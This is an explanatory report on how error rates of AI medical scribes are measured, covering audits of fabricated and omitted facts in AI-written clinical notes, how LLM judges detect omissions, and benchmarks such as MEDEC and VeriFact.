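3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each remaining candidate. It counted as an error if both upheld it. If they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

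This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

There were fewer errors than findings, because several passes could report the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors, although a cruder grouping gave 352 to 529. Duplicates don't affect the share of notes with an error, but that share is probably too low, because it leaves out any real errors that the twelve passes missed, the importance ratings removed or the panel wrongly refuted. It also depends on the mix of consultations, since it was 43.4% for the British consultations and 17% for the ones the researchers wrote.

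### What the scribes got wrong

During one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The scribe's note still had a physical examination section, which described the patient's rash. A later reader would think the doctor had seen the rash, when the patient had only described it. Two of the three scribes made this kind of error, in a total of ten consultations.

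The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. One note recorded half the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might wrongly withhold it.

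Another 93 findings were invented names or sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe wrote "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The researchers had not given the scribes any patient records, which would normally supply such details. Excluding the invented identities and a smaller group of invented calendar dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. The share might be even lower for a scribe connected to patient records, because records might also prevent other errors.

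Scribe A had a different weakness. In 22 consultations, its notes left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud.

### The same candidates under different instructions

To test the standard itself, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, covering 1,295 candidate errors. They used the same transcripts and settings and changed only the instruction.

Under the strict instruction, the model had to refute a candidate if it had any defensible reason to, such as the discrepancy being clinically immaterial or a normal documentation convention. If uncertain, it had to reject the candidate. Under the lenient instruction, it had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

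| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld every error that the strict panel had upheld and added 889 more. Much of the difference came from problems that are real but easy to excuse. For example, the lenient review upheld 88.5% of the complaints that text was under the wrong heading, compared with 4.3% for the strict panel. Claude Opus 5 upheld 79% of all candidates in the lenient review, but it had also proposed them, so a different model might have upheld fewer. GPT-5.5 might have upheld more, because it upheld candidates more often under the strict instruction.

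The number of notes flagged also depends on the model. With the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged nearly twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5, so a hospital that changed the model behind its audit could see its reported error rate nearly double without any change in its notes. Two audits can also report the same rate but flag different notes. The full panel and Claude Opus 5 alone each flagged 32 of the 115 notes, but Claude did not flag five of the panel's 32.

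Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. For example, if a patient describes burning pain after meals and the scribe writes "reflux", one reviewer may call this a hallucination and another a fair summary.

We can't tell from the experiment which standard gives the true rate. A lenient standard is useful for keeping records tidy, but a hospital can learn almost nothing about danger from a rate of 96.5%. The strict standard would be more useful for judging danger if the candidate errors it rejected were harmless, but the clinicians who checked some of them thought otherwise.

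### Two clinicians check the AI panel

A physician on the research team reviewed 30 items without knowing the panel's verdicts. Of these, 21 were verified findings and nine were candidates that the panel had rejected despite rating them important. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 findings (95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 99%), but also judged all nine rejected candidates to be real failures. An independent clinician then reviewed 12 other findings and four other rejected candidates, and judged all 16 to be real failures.

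The panel therefore seems to have raised few false alarms but rejected many real errors. It rejected 1,697 candidates that it rated important. Finding nine genuine errors out of nine is compatible with a true share as low as about 70%. Even at 70%, nearly 1,200 of the rejected candidates would be real errors, and the number of findings would almost triple.

The clinicians may have been inclined to agree with anything they were shown, since they accepted 45 of 46 items and none was a deliberate fake. Another check suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The same physician-researcher reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, and considered eight of the rejections fair but couldn't judge the other two. However, the reviewer saw only part of the note for most of those ten items.

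Both clinicians received a description of each suspected error and the relevant quotations, so these checks don't measure how well clinicians find errors on their own. Even with this help, the independent clinician needed 44 minutes to assess 16 items.

Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint that addresses the question more directly. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things that clinicians don't consider errors. Further work by the same group gives some support to the second explanation. Ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine and agreed only weakly, with a chance-corrected score of 0.24.

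### Limits of the audit

Fox and colleagues did the study at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools. This gives them an interest in showing that AI scribes need evaluation, but not in favouring any particular scribe. They used none of Composo's products in the study. They published their instructions, code and all 618 findings with quotations from the transcripts. Outsiders can check the method but can't reproduce the figures for each scribe, because the researchers withheld the notes and the scribes' names.

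The panel ran only once, so nobody knows how much its count would vary if it reviewed the same notes again. The consultations were all in English and covered only British primary care and American clinic visits, and real visits are often longer and messier than these.

The largest gap is the lack of clinician-written notes for comparison. Errors appeared in 31.3% of AI notes, but we can't tell whether doctors do better or worse without counting errors in their notes the same way. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, the vendor's comparison by Palm and colleagues, did include physicians' notes of the same 97 visits. According to Fox and colleagues, its raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. A buyer who saw only the 31% would probably overestimate how much worse the AI did. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may also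 have been reasonable inferences, in which case some of the AI's probably were too.

### Errors per sentence and errors per note

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reported rates that look far lower. Fifty doctors helped check 450 notes, most or all of them written by a 2023 version of GPT-4. Two doctors compared each sentence of a note with the transcript, using software that highlighted the closest matches, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). They also judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

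A patient's record contains whole notes, however, so the more useful figure is the chance that a note contains an error. If each sentence has the same independent chance h of containing a hallucination, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − h)^n

If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing an error, a note of 30 sentences, about the average length in the study, has a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853^30). The same calculation works for omissions, using the average transcript length of 110 sentences. The doctors called an error major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

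| Error | Share of sentences | Chance of at least one per note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any hallucination | 1.47% | 36% |
| Major hallucination | 0.65% | 18% |
| Any omission | 3.45% | 98% |
| Major omission | 0.58% | 47% |

These conversions are probably too high, because real errors cluster. The researchers tried 18 set-ups with 25 notes each, and one set-up produced 54 hallucinated sentences, all within its 25 notes. Even if the other 137 hallucinated sentences were all in different notes, at most 162 of the 450 notes (36%) contained one.

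The clustering also means that the averages don't describe any particular product. They include set-ups that the researchers abandoned as well as their best ones, which had one or two major hallucinations in 25 notes. The best results may overstate performance, because the researchers chose them after repeated adjustments on a small set of consultations. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product.

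In the study's small comparison with people, notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations than the LLM's notes but fewer omissions. This suggests that some of what a sentence-by-sentence standard counts as hallucination is ordinary in medical writing.

The 36% is not directly comparable with the 31.3% in the audit of three scribes, even though both studies used some of the same British consultations. The 36% covers only hallucinations, while the 31.3% covers errors of every kind, and the reviewers used different standards, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

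### Why omissions make up 54% or 86% of errors

Published audits also disagree about which errors are most common. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripted visits aloud to two commercial scribes and then looked for errors in the notes. They found 127 errors in 31 of 44 notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

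*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) checked ChatGPT-4's notes of 14 simulated visits against lists of the facts that a good note of each visit should contain. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) used checklists from the same project to check the notes of five scribes, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions. In Fox's audit, omissions made up only 23.1% of the findings.

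Checklists probably raise the share of errors that are omissions, because they count every missing item as one omission, whether it is the patient's appetite or a decision to admit the patient to hospital. Fox's strict panel lowered that share by upholding 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a suspected fabrication against the transcript, but has to judge what belongs in the note before calling something an omission. The panel also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which explained ten of 40 rejections that the researchers examined. If the panel had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the most common error.

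Differences in reviewing can't explain everything, because the same reviewers assessed both of Biro's products and still found shares 29 points apart. The products themselves must have differed. The way a scribe gathers information also matters. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well as sound to record which medicines people took. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only ten of those errors were omissions.

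Even when accurate, the share of errors that are omissions is a poor guide to safety, because it also depends on the number of other errors. Biro's first product made 55 omissions and 11 other errors. If an update added 44 hallucinations and fixed nothing, the share of omissions would fall from 83% to 50%, although the notes would be much worse. The share of notes with an omission avoids this problem. It was 15.4% in Fox's audit, close to the 18% that physicians reported in the Davis pilot. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods probably missed some omissions.

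### What to ask about an error rate

A buyer's most basic question about an error rate is what it is a percentage of. A vendor could report Asgari's results as 98.5% of sentences being free of hallucinations, or as up to one note in three containing a hallucination. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* recorded only whether each kind of error occurred at all. By that measure, all six scribes it compared made omissions, yet their notes were rated good or excellent.

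The buyer should then ask to see the instructions that the reviewers followed, including whether to count minor errors and facts in the wrong section. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical. NHS England tells buyers to obtain error rates, but there is no agreed standard for producing them, so two suppliers can answer honestly with figures that can't be compared.

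As with quality ratings, a fair comparison of products needs the same reviewers and consultations. Even then, small differences may mean little. In Fox's audit, 42.3% of Scribe C's notes had errors, compared with 40.4% of Scribe B's. Excluding invented identities and dates reversed the order, to 30.3% for Scribe C and 31.9% for Scribe B.

A buyer can also run the audit on its own consultations, and should include some clinician-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues spent only about $530 on the AI models for all 565 notes, although a hospital using real consultations would need data-protection agreements before sending them to two AI companies. It would also need a large enough sample. The 115-note sample gave a 95% confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten points.

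## Whether an AI judge can find what a note leaves out

The AI panel in Fox's audit upheld suspected fabrications about four times as often as suspected omissions. The panel's strict instructions may explain part of that gap, but LLM judges may also be worse at recognising omissions than false statements. Researchers already use LLM judges to score how complete medical text is, according to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026).

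### Checking the statements a text contains

LLM judges can do well when they have a specific statement to check. VeriFact, a system from Stanford, checks hospital summaries against the patient's record (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025). It splits a summary into simple statements, such as "the patient has a history of COPD", and searches the record for facts related to each one. An LLM then decides whether those facts support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it.

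The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by clinicians and some by an LLM. The final dataset has 13,070 statements, according to *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026). Three clinicians labelled each statement, and their majority verdict was the standard for judging VeriFact. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' verdicts 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

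The 88.5% is how often clinicians, who can each be wrong, agreed with one another, whereas the 93.2% is how often VeriFact agreed with a consensus, in which many individual mistakes cancel out. Chung and colleagues take an earlier version of this result as a sign that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at checking facts, but the gap between the two percentages doesn't by itself show that. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and each clinician independently gives the right one with probability p. Two clinicians then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.885 when p is about 0.94. Under these assumptions, a typical clinician would match a perfect standard about 94% of the time, roughly as often as VeriFact matched the consensus. VeriFact's rate is still impressive for software, since the clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the labelling.

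An AI judge can also agree with clinicians on most statements and still catch few errors. In one example summary from the researchers, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 statements as supported. If those verdicts were right, a system that approved everything would have scored 90% without catching any errors. The clinicians often disagreed about errors. When at least one of them called a simple statement from an LLM-written summary unsupported, pairs of clinicians agreed on it only 34.0% of the time. When three people split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so a figure this close to a third suggests that all three rarely called the same statement unsupported.

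HLTH notes that VeriFact can't detect omissions. VeriFact starts from the statements in the summary, so if the summary leaves out apixaban, it has no statement about apixaban to look up.

LLM judges can also approve bad text even when they are given the right answer. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 142 LLM answers about rare diagnostic cases that medical experts had scored as failures. The judges also received the correct diagnosis and the experts' rubric. GPT-4o-mini still passed 47.9% of the failures, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score. All four judges were small, older models. The test contained only failures, so it doesn't show how often a stricter judge would have rejected good answers. The judges also had to assess a whole chain of reasoning, which is probably harder than checking one statement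 against a record.

Other studies have found that LLM judges' ratings of overall quality are close to experts' ratings. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a judge that scored summaries of patient records using the PDSQI-9, a quality rating instrument. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a clinician. But an LLM, like a person, can rate a summary's quality without finding its errors.

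### Why clinicians' notes failed as an answer key

To test whether judges can detect omissions, researchers need notes in which they know exactly what is missing. The usual standard is a reference note, a clinician's own note on the same consultation. Fox and colleagues first examined whether reference notes are accurate enough for this purpose in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion to their audit.

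An LLM compared 98 reference notes with their transcripts. The notes came from two public collections of simulated consultations, one British and one American. All 98 contained at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how someone understands or manages the patient. The British notes averaged 10.7 of these and the American notes 7.1. Missing facts were the most common problem, but some notes stated a doctor's guess as fact. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

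The figure of 100% comes from a single model applying a strict standard. The British notes are short by design, so clinicians may have left out many of the "missing" facts on purpose. But even if the model counted twice as many material discrepancies as it should have, the average British note would still have about five. A researcher who graded an AI scribe against these notes might mark it down for correctly recording something the clinician had left out, or fail to notice an allergy that both had missed.

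### Removing one fact from a correct note

Fox and colleagues therefore built a new answer key from the transcripts:

1. An LLM listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Three further checks looked for unsupported facts, for trivia or important gaps, and for information from outside the transcript.
2. The researchers used the list to correct the reference note, which gave them a "clean" note.
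3. They removed one fact from a copy of the clean note to make a flawed twin. LLMs from two different companies checked that the fact was gone as intended, that the other facts remained and that the note still read naturally.

The first step seems reliable. For consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the LLM found 646 of the 650 facts (99.4%) they had listed. However, its lists were much longer than theirs, with about 42 facts instead of 24, so the researchers kept only the facts that a competent clinician would expect in the note. The second step was less successful, since 17 of the 98 corrected notes still failed the strictest check.

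Removing a fact completely was surprisingly hard, because 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace passed the checks. The final test has 293 flawed twins with omissions, of three kinds. As an invented example, suppose the patient takes apixaban:

- In 150 notes the fact is completely gone, as if the note never mentioned a blood thinner.
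- In 86 a fragment survives, such as "takes a blood thinner" without the drug's name.
- In 57 the main statement is gone but a full restatement survives elsewhere, as if the medication list omitted apixaban but the plan said "continue apixaban".

For comparison, 202 other twins contain a commission error, either an added or an altered statement.

### Two ways to score a judge

Paired discrimination measures how often a judge scores a flawed note lower than the clean version of the same note. It is the share of pairs in which the judge does this, plus half the share of ties, so random guessing gives 0.5. One judge scored the flawed note lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585.

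In practice a hospital has only one version of each note, so the judge has to find errors without a second version for comparison. Single-note detection is the share of flawed notes that the judge flags, and it means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean notes that it flags. Fox and colleagues considered a judge usable only if it flagged no more than 10% of clean notes and flagged flawed notes more often than clean ones, by a larger margin than chance would explain.

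The researchers tested eight designs for the AI judge, all using the same GPT model. Each design combined three choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

| What the judge checked and how | Paired discrimination, commission errors | Paired discrimination, omissions | Omissions caught | False alarms |
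| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight designs, paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for commission errors and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. None of the eight was usable for finding omissions in single notes. For example, the second judge in the table had a catch rate of 42.3%. If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would flag about 85 of those and 257 of the other 800. Only a quarter of its flags would be right, compared with a fifth if notes were picked at random.

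The researchers built the commission errors earlier than most of the omissions, so the two sets may differ in other ways. But the gap was slightly wider when they counted only the newer omissions. The best design also did well on altered statements in MEDEC, a separate set of errors labelled by physicians. People may not share this weakness, since physicians in Biro's simulation missed omissions and factual errors about equally often.

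### Why wording and voting barely helped

Most changes affected how many notes the judges flagged but hardly improved which ones they chose. When the researchers told the simplest yes/no judge to also check for missing information, its catch rate rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 8.9% to 31.8%.

Asking the judge in the worked example eight times instead of once, and combining its answers by vote, helped only slightly. Ties fell from 63% to 41% of pairs. The judge scored the flawed note lower in 43% of pairs, up from 27%, but it also scored the clean note lower in about 16%, up from 10%. As a result, paired discrimination rose only from 0.585 to 0.634. Voting reduces random variation, but it can't reveal a fact that the judge overlooks every time.

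The researchers also edited the prompt of a judge their company already used. The prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help. With the line deleted, the catch rate was 13.1%, and replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The share of clean notes flagged stayed at 12.1%, so this was a real improvement, but that share was still too high for the judge to count as usable.

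Finally, they tried GEPA, a program that has an LLM repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt improved paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on 47 others. Both differences could be due to chance.

Fox and colleagues think these changes failed because an omission leaves an LLM judge, like a human reader, with no text to check. The question "is anything missing?" doesn't identify a particular fact, so the judge has to work out what to look for. They cite AbsenceBench, a non-medical test in which language models found inserted text far more easily than deleted text. Inserting a marker at each deletion made up much of the difference, but nobody checking a real note knows where the omissions are.

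### The same problem in answers to patients

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness when LLM judges looked for omissions in chatbots' answers to patients (*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, 2026). They tested three judges (Llama 3.3-70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-5 Mini) on two sets of answers, MedExpert and part of HealthBench.

The judges' AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. This measure resembles paired discrimination, except that the two texts usually answer different questions. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to review 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

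Giving the judges examples and telling them to search for omissions had mixed results. On HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini's catch rate with a three-point scale rose from 39% to 57%, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58, so it flagged more answers but was no better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, which suggests prompting can help a weak judge somewhat.

When an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. For example, when a pregnant woman asked about exercise, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't say when to stop and seek care. The judge's suggestion also seems useful, so a judge that disagreed with the clinician wasn't necessarily wrong. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also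 classified the reasons, and the 24.6% figure combines results from weaker and stronger judges.

People also find completeness harder to agree on. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared ratings of LLM answers to questions about eye problems. An LLM judge and a senior ophthalmologist had a kappa of 0.788 for accuracy but only 0.436 for completeness. The ophthalmologist and a junior colleague had a kappa of 0.664 for accuracy and 0.572 for completeness. The drop was larger for the LLM, but part of the difficulty is deciding what an answer should contain. Fox's test avoids most of this problem because it checks whether a particular fact from the transcript is in the note.

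### Checking the facts one at a time

The remedy that Fox and colleagues propose replaces one open question with many closed ones. They built a pipeline, a fixed sequence of LLM calls, that works as follows:

1. One call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. Another removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the rest.
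3. The judge checks whether each fact is in the note, and looks again for any that seem absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

The last step affects how many omissions the judge catches. The researchers first tried averaging the results into a coverage score, but one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and flawed notes 92.9%. On a subset of the notes, a cut-off on the coverage score caught 7.6% of omissions and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%, both with false alarms at 2.1%.

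An AI judge does better when it checks each fact separately than when it is only given a list of facts. On the same subset, a judge that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination of 0.570. Adding the pipeline's list to its prompt raised this to 0.634, and a simpler version of the pipeline that checked each fact separately reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, and separate verdicts account for most of the rest.

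The pipeline works much like the method the researchers used to build the test, which could give it an unfair advantage. They partly address this by testing a cruder fact-checking method, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts and did about as well on paired discrimination. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed, without knowing which system had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician was one of the researchers, who designed the pipeline and sell evaluation tools. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* provides some independent support, reporting that a jury of LLMs replicated experts' judgement when checking facts in clinical summaries.

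### Two versions with different strengths

The second version of the remedy uses a single prompt, which GEPA had produced in an earlier search. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The prompt did poorly at first because the judge couldn't reason before answering. Once it could, the judge gave most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

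| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired discrimination, omissions | 0.795 | 0.670 |
| Paired discrimination, commission errors | 0.661 | 0.978 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Cost | $0.45 per note | $0.046 per call |

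If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the pipeline would flag about 71 notes, 49 of them correctly. The single prompt would flag about 123, 74 of them correctly. Both do much better than the earlier judges, but each would still miss well over half of the omissions.

The single prompt looks better for screening many notes cheaply. The pipeline is more helpful to whoever corrects the note, because "the clindamycin allergy is missing" takes less time to check than a low score. But the pipeline is poor at spotting commission errors, since adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any facts. A hospital using it would need a second judge for those errors.

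The pipeline's severity grades also need improvement. Of ten facts that the pipeline had labeled critical, the same physician rated only one as critical at first, and six after reviewing them again with more context. The physician did consider all ten clinically important.

### When the fact survives under another heading

Neither the pipeline nor the single prompt could reliably find an omission if the note stated the omitted fact elsewhere. The pipeline caught the omission in none of the 57 such notes. The single prompt caught it in four (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate. The single prompt caught 53.3% of complete omissions and 27.9% of those that left a fragment of the fact in the note.

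In 55 of the 61 examples the researchers built, the fact was still in the note but under a different heading from the statement they had removed. A pharmacist who checks only the medication list would miss apixaban if the note mentioned it only in the plan. You could argue that these notes aren't deficient, because the fact is still there and a doctor who reads the whole note would probably find it. In 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment or plan.

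Checking each section separately might solve this. The judge would look for apixaban in the medication list, not just anywhere in the note. Fox and colleagues suggest this approach but haven't tested it.

### More reasoning and a different model

The researchers had the eight judges answer without reasoning first, to match the cost and speed limits of ordinary evaluation. This probably lowered their scores. Letting the plain scoring judge reason raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. Adding the fact list brought it to 0.699, still below the 0.786 from separate checks. Reasoning also improved performance on commission errors, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close.

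The plain scoring judge did better on single notes with a Gemini model, catching 19.1% to 20.5% of omissions with false alarms between 0.9% and 3.6%. That meets the researchers' own definition of usable, but the Gemini model couldn't run without reasoning, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning. The pipeline's advantage also shrank. With false alarms at 2.1% for both, the pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions and the plain judge caught 16.5%. Stronger models may therefore make the pipeline less necessary, but even with Gemini, the plain judge missed about four omissions in five.

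### Applying the judges to real scribe notes

The benchmark's clean notes are more complete than any note an AI scribe is likely to write, so Fox and colleagues also tried both versions on 261 notes from their audit of three commercial scribes. The audit's panel had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and no errors in the other 174.

The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the notes without one. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the audit cleared notes by a strict standard, and under a lenient one nearly every note in a sample had something to correct. The actual false-alarm rates are therefore probably lower, by an unknown amount.

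A hospital can't just reuse the cut-offs from the benchmark. When the researchers used the real notes to set a new cut-off for the single prompt, the prompt caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions with 5.2% false alarms. The best of the eight original judges caught 29.9% with 9.8% false alarms, so the prompt's advantage was much smaller than on the benchmark. The new cut-off might also do worse on other notes, since the researchers chose it after seeing the results on these. They didn't adjust the pipeline, so it has no usable setting for real notes yet.

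The pipeline's explanations were more reliable than its cut-off. It flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them (76%) it named the same missing fact as the audit. This figure is rough because the researchers matched the facts by comparing words, but it suggests that most of these flags would direct a clinician to the right part of the transcript.

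## Benchmarks with known errors and physician-written criteria: MEDEC, MedVAL-Bench and HealthBench

The flawed notes that Fox and colleagues built to test AI judges are a small benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with an answer key. Larger public benchmarks let a hospital or vendor test a medical LLM before anyone uses it on patients. Because researchers know which texts contain errors, they can measure the share that a system catches. Software can rerun the test cheaply each time a vendor changes the model behind a product. Every system is also tested on the same cases, whereas suppliers' own error rates come from different ones. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models through up to 30 medical benchmarks, far too much for a panel of clinicians to read.

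MEDEC and MedVAL-Bench test how well a system checks text, so they matter most to a hospital that wants an LLM judge to screen drafts. HealthBench tests the answers an LLM writes and uses an LLM judge to score them.

### MEDEC: one wrong statement or none

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public benchmark for finding and correcting errors in clinical notes. Each of its 3,848 texts is either correct or contains exactly one error, which can be a wrong diagnosis, a wrong next step in managing the patient, a wrong drug, another wrong treatment, or the wrong organism named as the cause of an illness. The researchers chose these five types because they come up most often in medical board exam questions.

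Most of the texts (3,360) come from MedQA, a collection of exam questions. Annotators with medical backgrounds wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into each patient description. In one text, a four-year-old boy has had repeated bacterial infections, two of his mother's brothers died after similar illnesses, and tests find no antibodies in his blood. The diagnosis in the flawed version is common variable immunodeficiency, but the history points to Bruton agammaglobulinemia, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys.

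The other 488 texts are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students altered half of them by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one. Each replacement had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader could find it without a transcript.

A system must say whether a text contains an error, identify the sentence containing it, and write a corrected version. Of the 925 texts in the test set, 51.3% contain an error, so a system that flagged every text would be right that often. Two doctors did the same tasks on 569 of these texts. *MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) later tested newer models on the 597 test texts that came from exams.

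| Reader | Flag accuracy, all texts | Location accuracy, all texts | Flag accuracy, exam texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% | 81.3% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% | 72.9% |
| o3 | – | – | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 71.7% |

Ben Abacha and colleagues concluded that doctors still outperformed the models. This is true for the test set as a whole, but on the exam texts the two doctors scored 12 points apart, and three of the four models scored between them. Two doctors are too few to establish what "physician level" means here.

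Finding the incorrect sentence can be harder than noticing that a note contains an error. On the hospital notes, Doctor 1's flag accuracy was 76%, but location accuracy was only 42%. In about a third of those notes, the doctor correctly reported an error but chose the wrong sentence. This may be a less serious failing than it seems, because each planted error contradicts other statements in the note, and a reader who notices the contradiction still has to decide which statement is false.

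Corrections are difficult to score automatically. The researchers used measures of similarity to a reference correction, such as ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. Doctor 1's corrections scored 0.45 out of 1 and Doctor 2's scored 0.71, probably in part because Doctor 1 wrote longer ones. Several models changed the boy's diagnosis to X-linked agammaglobulinemia, another name for the right disease that doesn't fully match the reference's wording. In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem, in which a wrong correction scores well. Suppose the reference gives the parasite *Schistosoma mansoni* as the cause of a patient's symptoms, and a model writes the same sentence with "hepatitis A" instead. Eight of the ten words match, so the wrong answer gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.8. Their alternative score also measures how many of the reference's key medical terms appear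 in the correction.

### High catch rates with many false alarms

Models with similar accuracy on MEDEC can make very different mistakes. Ben Abacha and colleagues' results imply that o1-preview caught 452 of the 475 errors (95%) but also flagged 278 of the 450 correct texts (62%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught fewer errors (63%) but also flagged fewer correct texts (22%). A hospital could reasonably prefer either model, depending on how much time its clinicians have to check false alarms.

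GPT-5 resembles o1-preview. Iwase and colleagues report its F1 score as well as its accuracy. With TP for errors caught, FP for false alarms and FN for errors missed,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

GPT-5's F1 of 0.78 and accuracy of 71.7% on 597 texts imply that it caught about 300 errors and misjudged 169 texts. Most of the misjudged texts must be false alarms, because GPT-5 located the faulty sentence in 90.7% of the flawed texts and so can't have missed many errors. It must therefore have flagged more than half of the correct texts.

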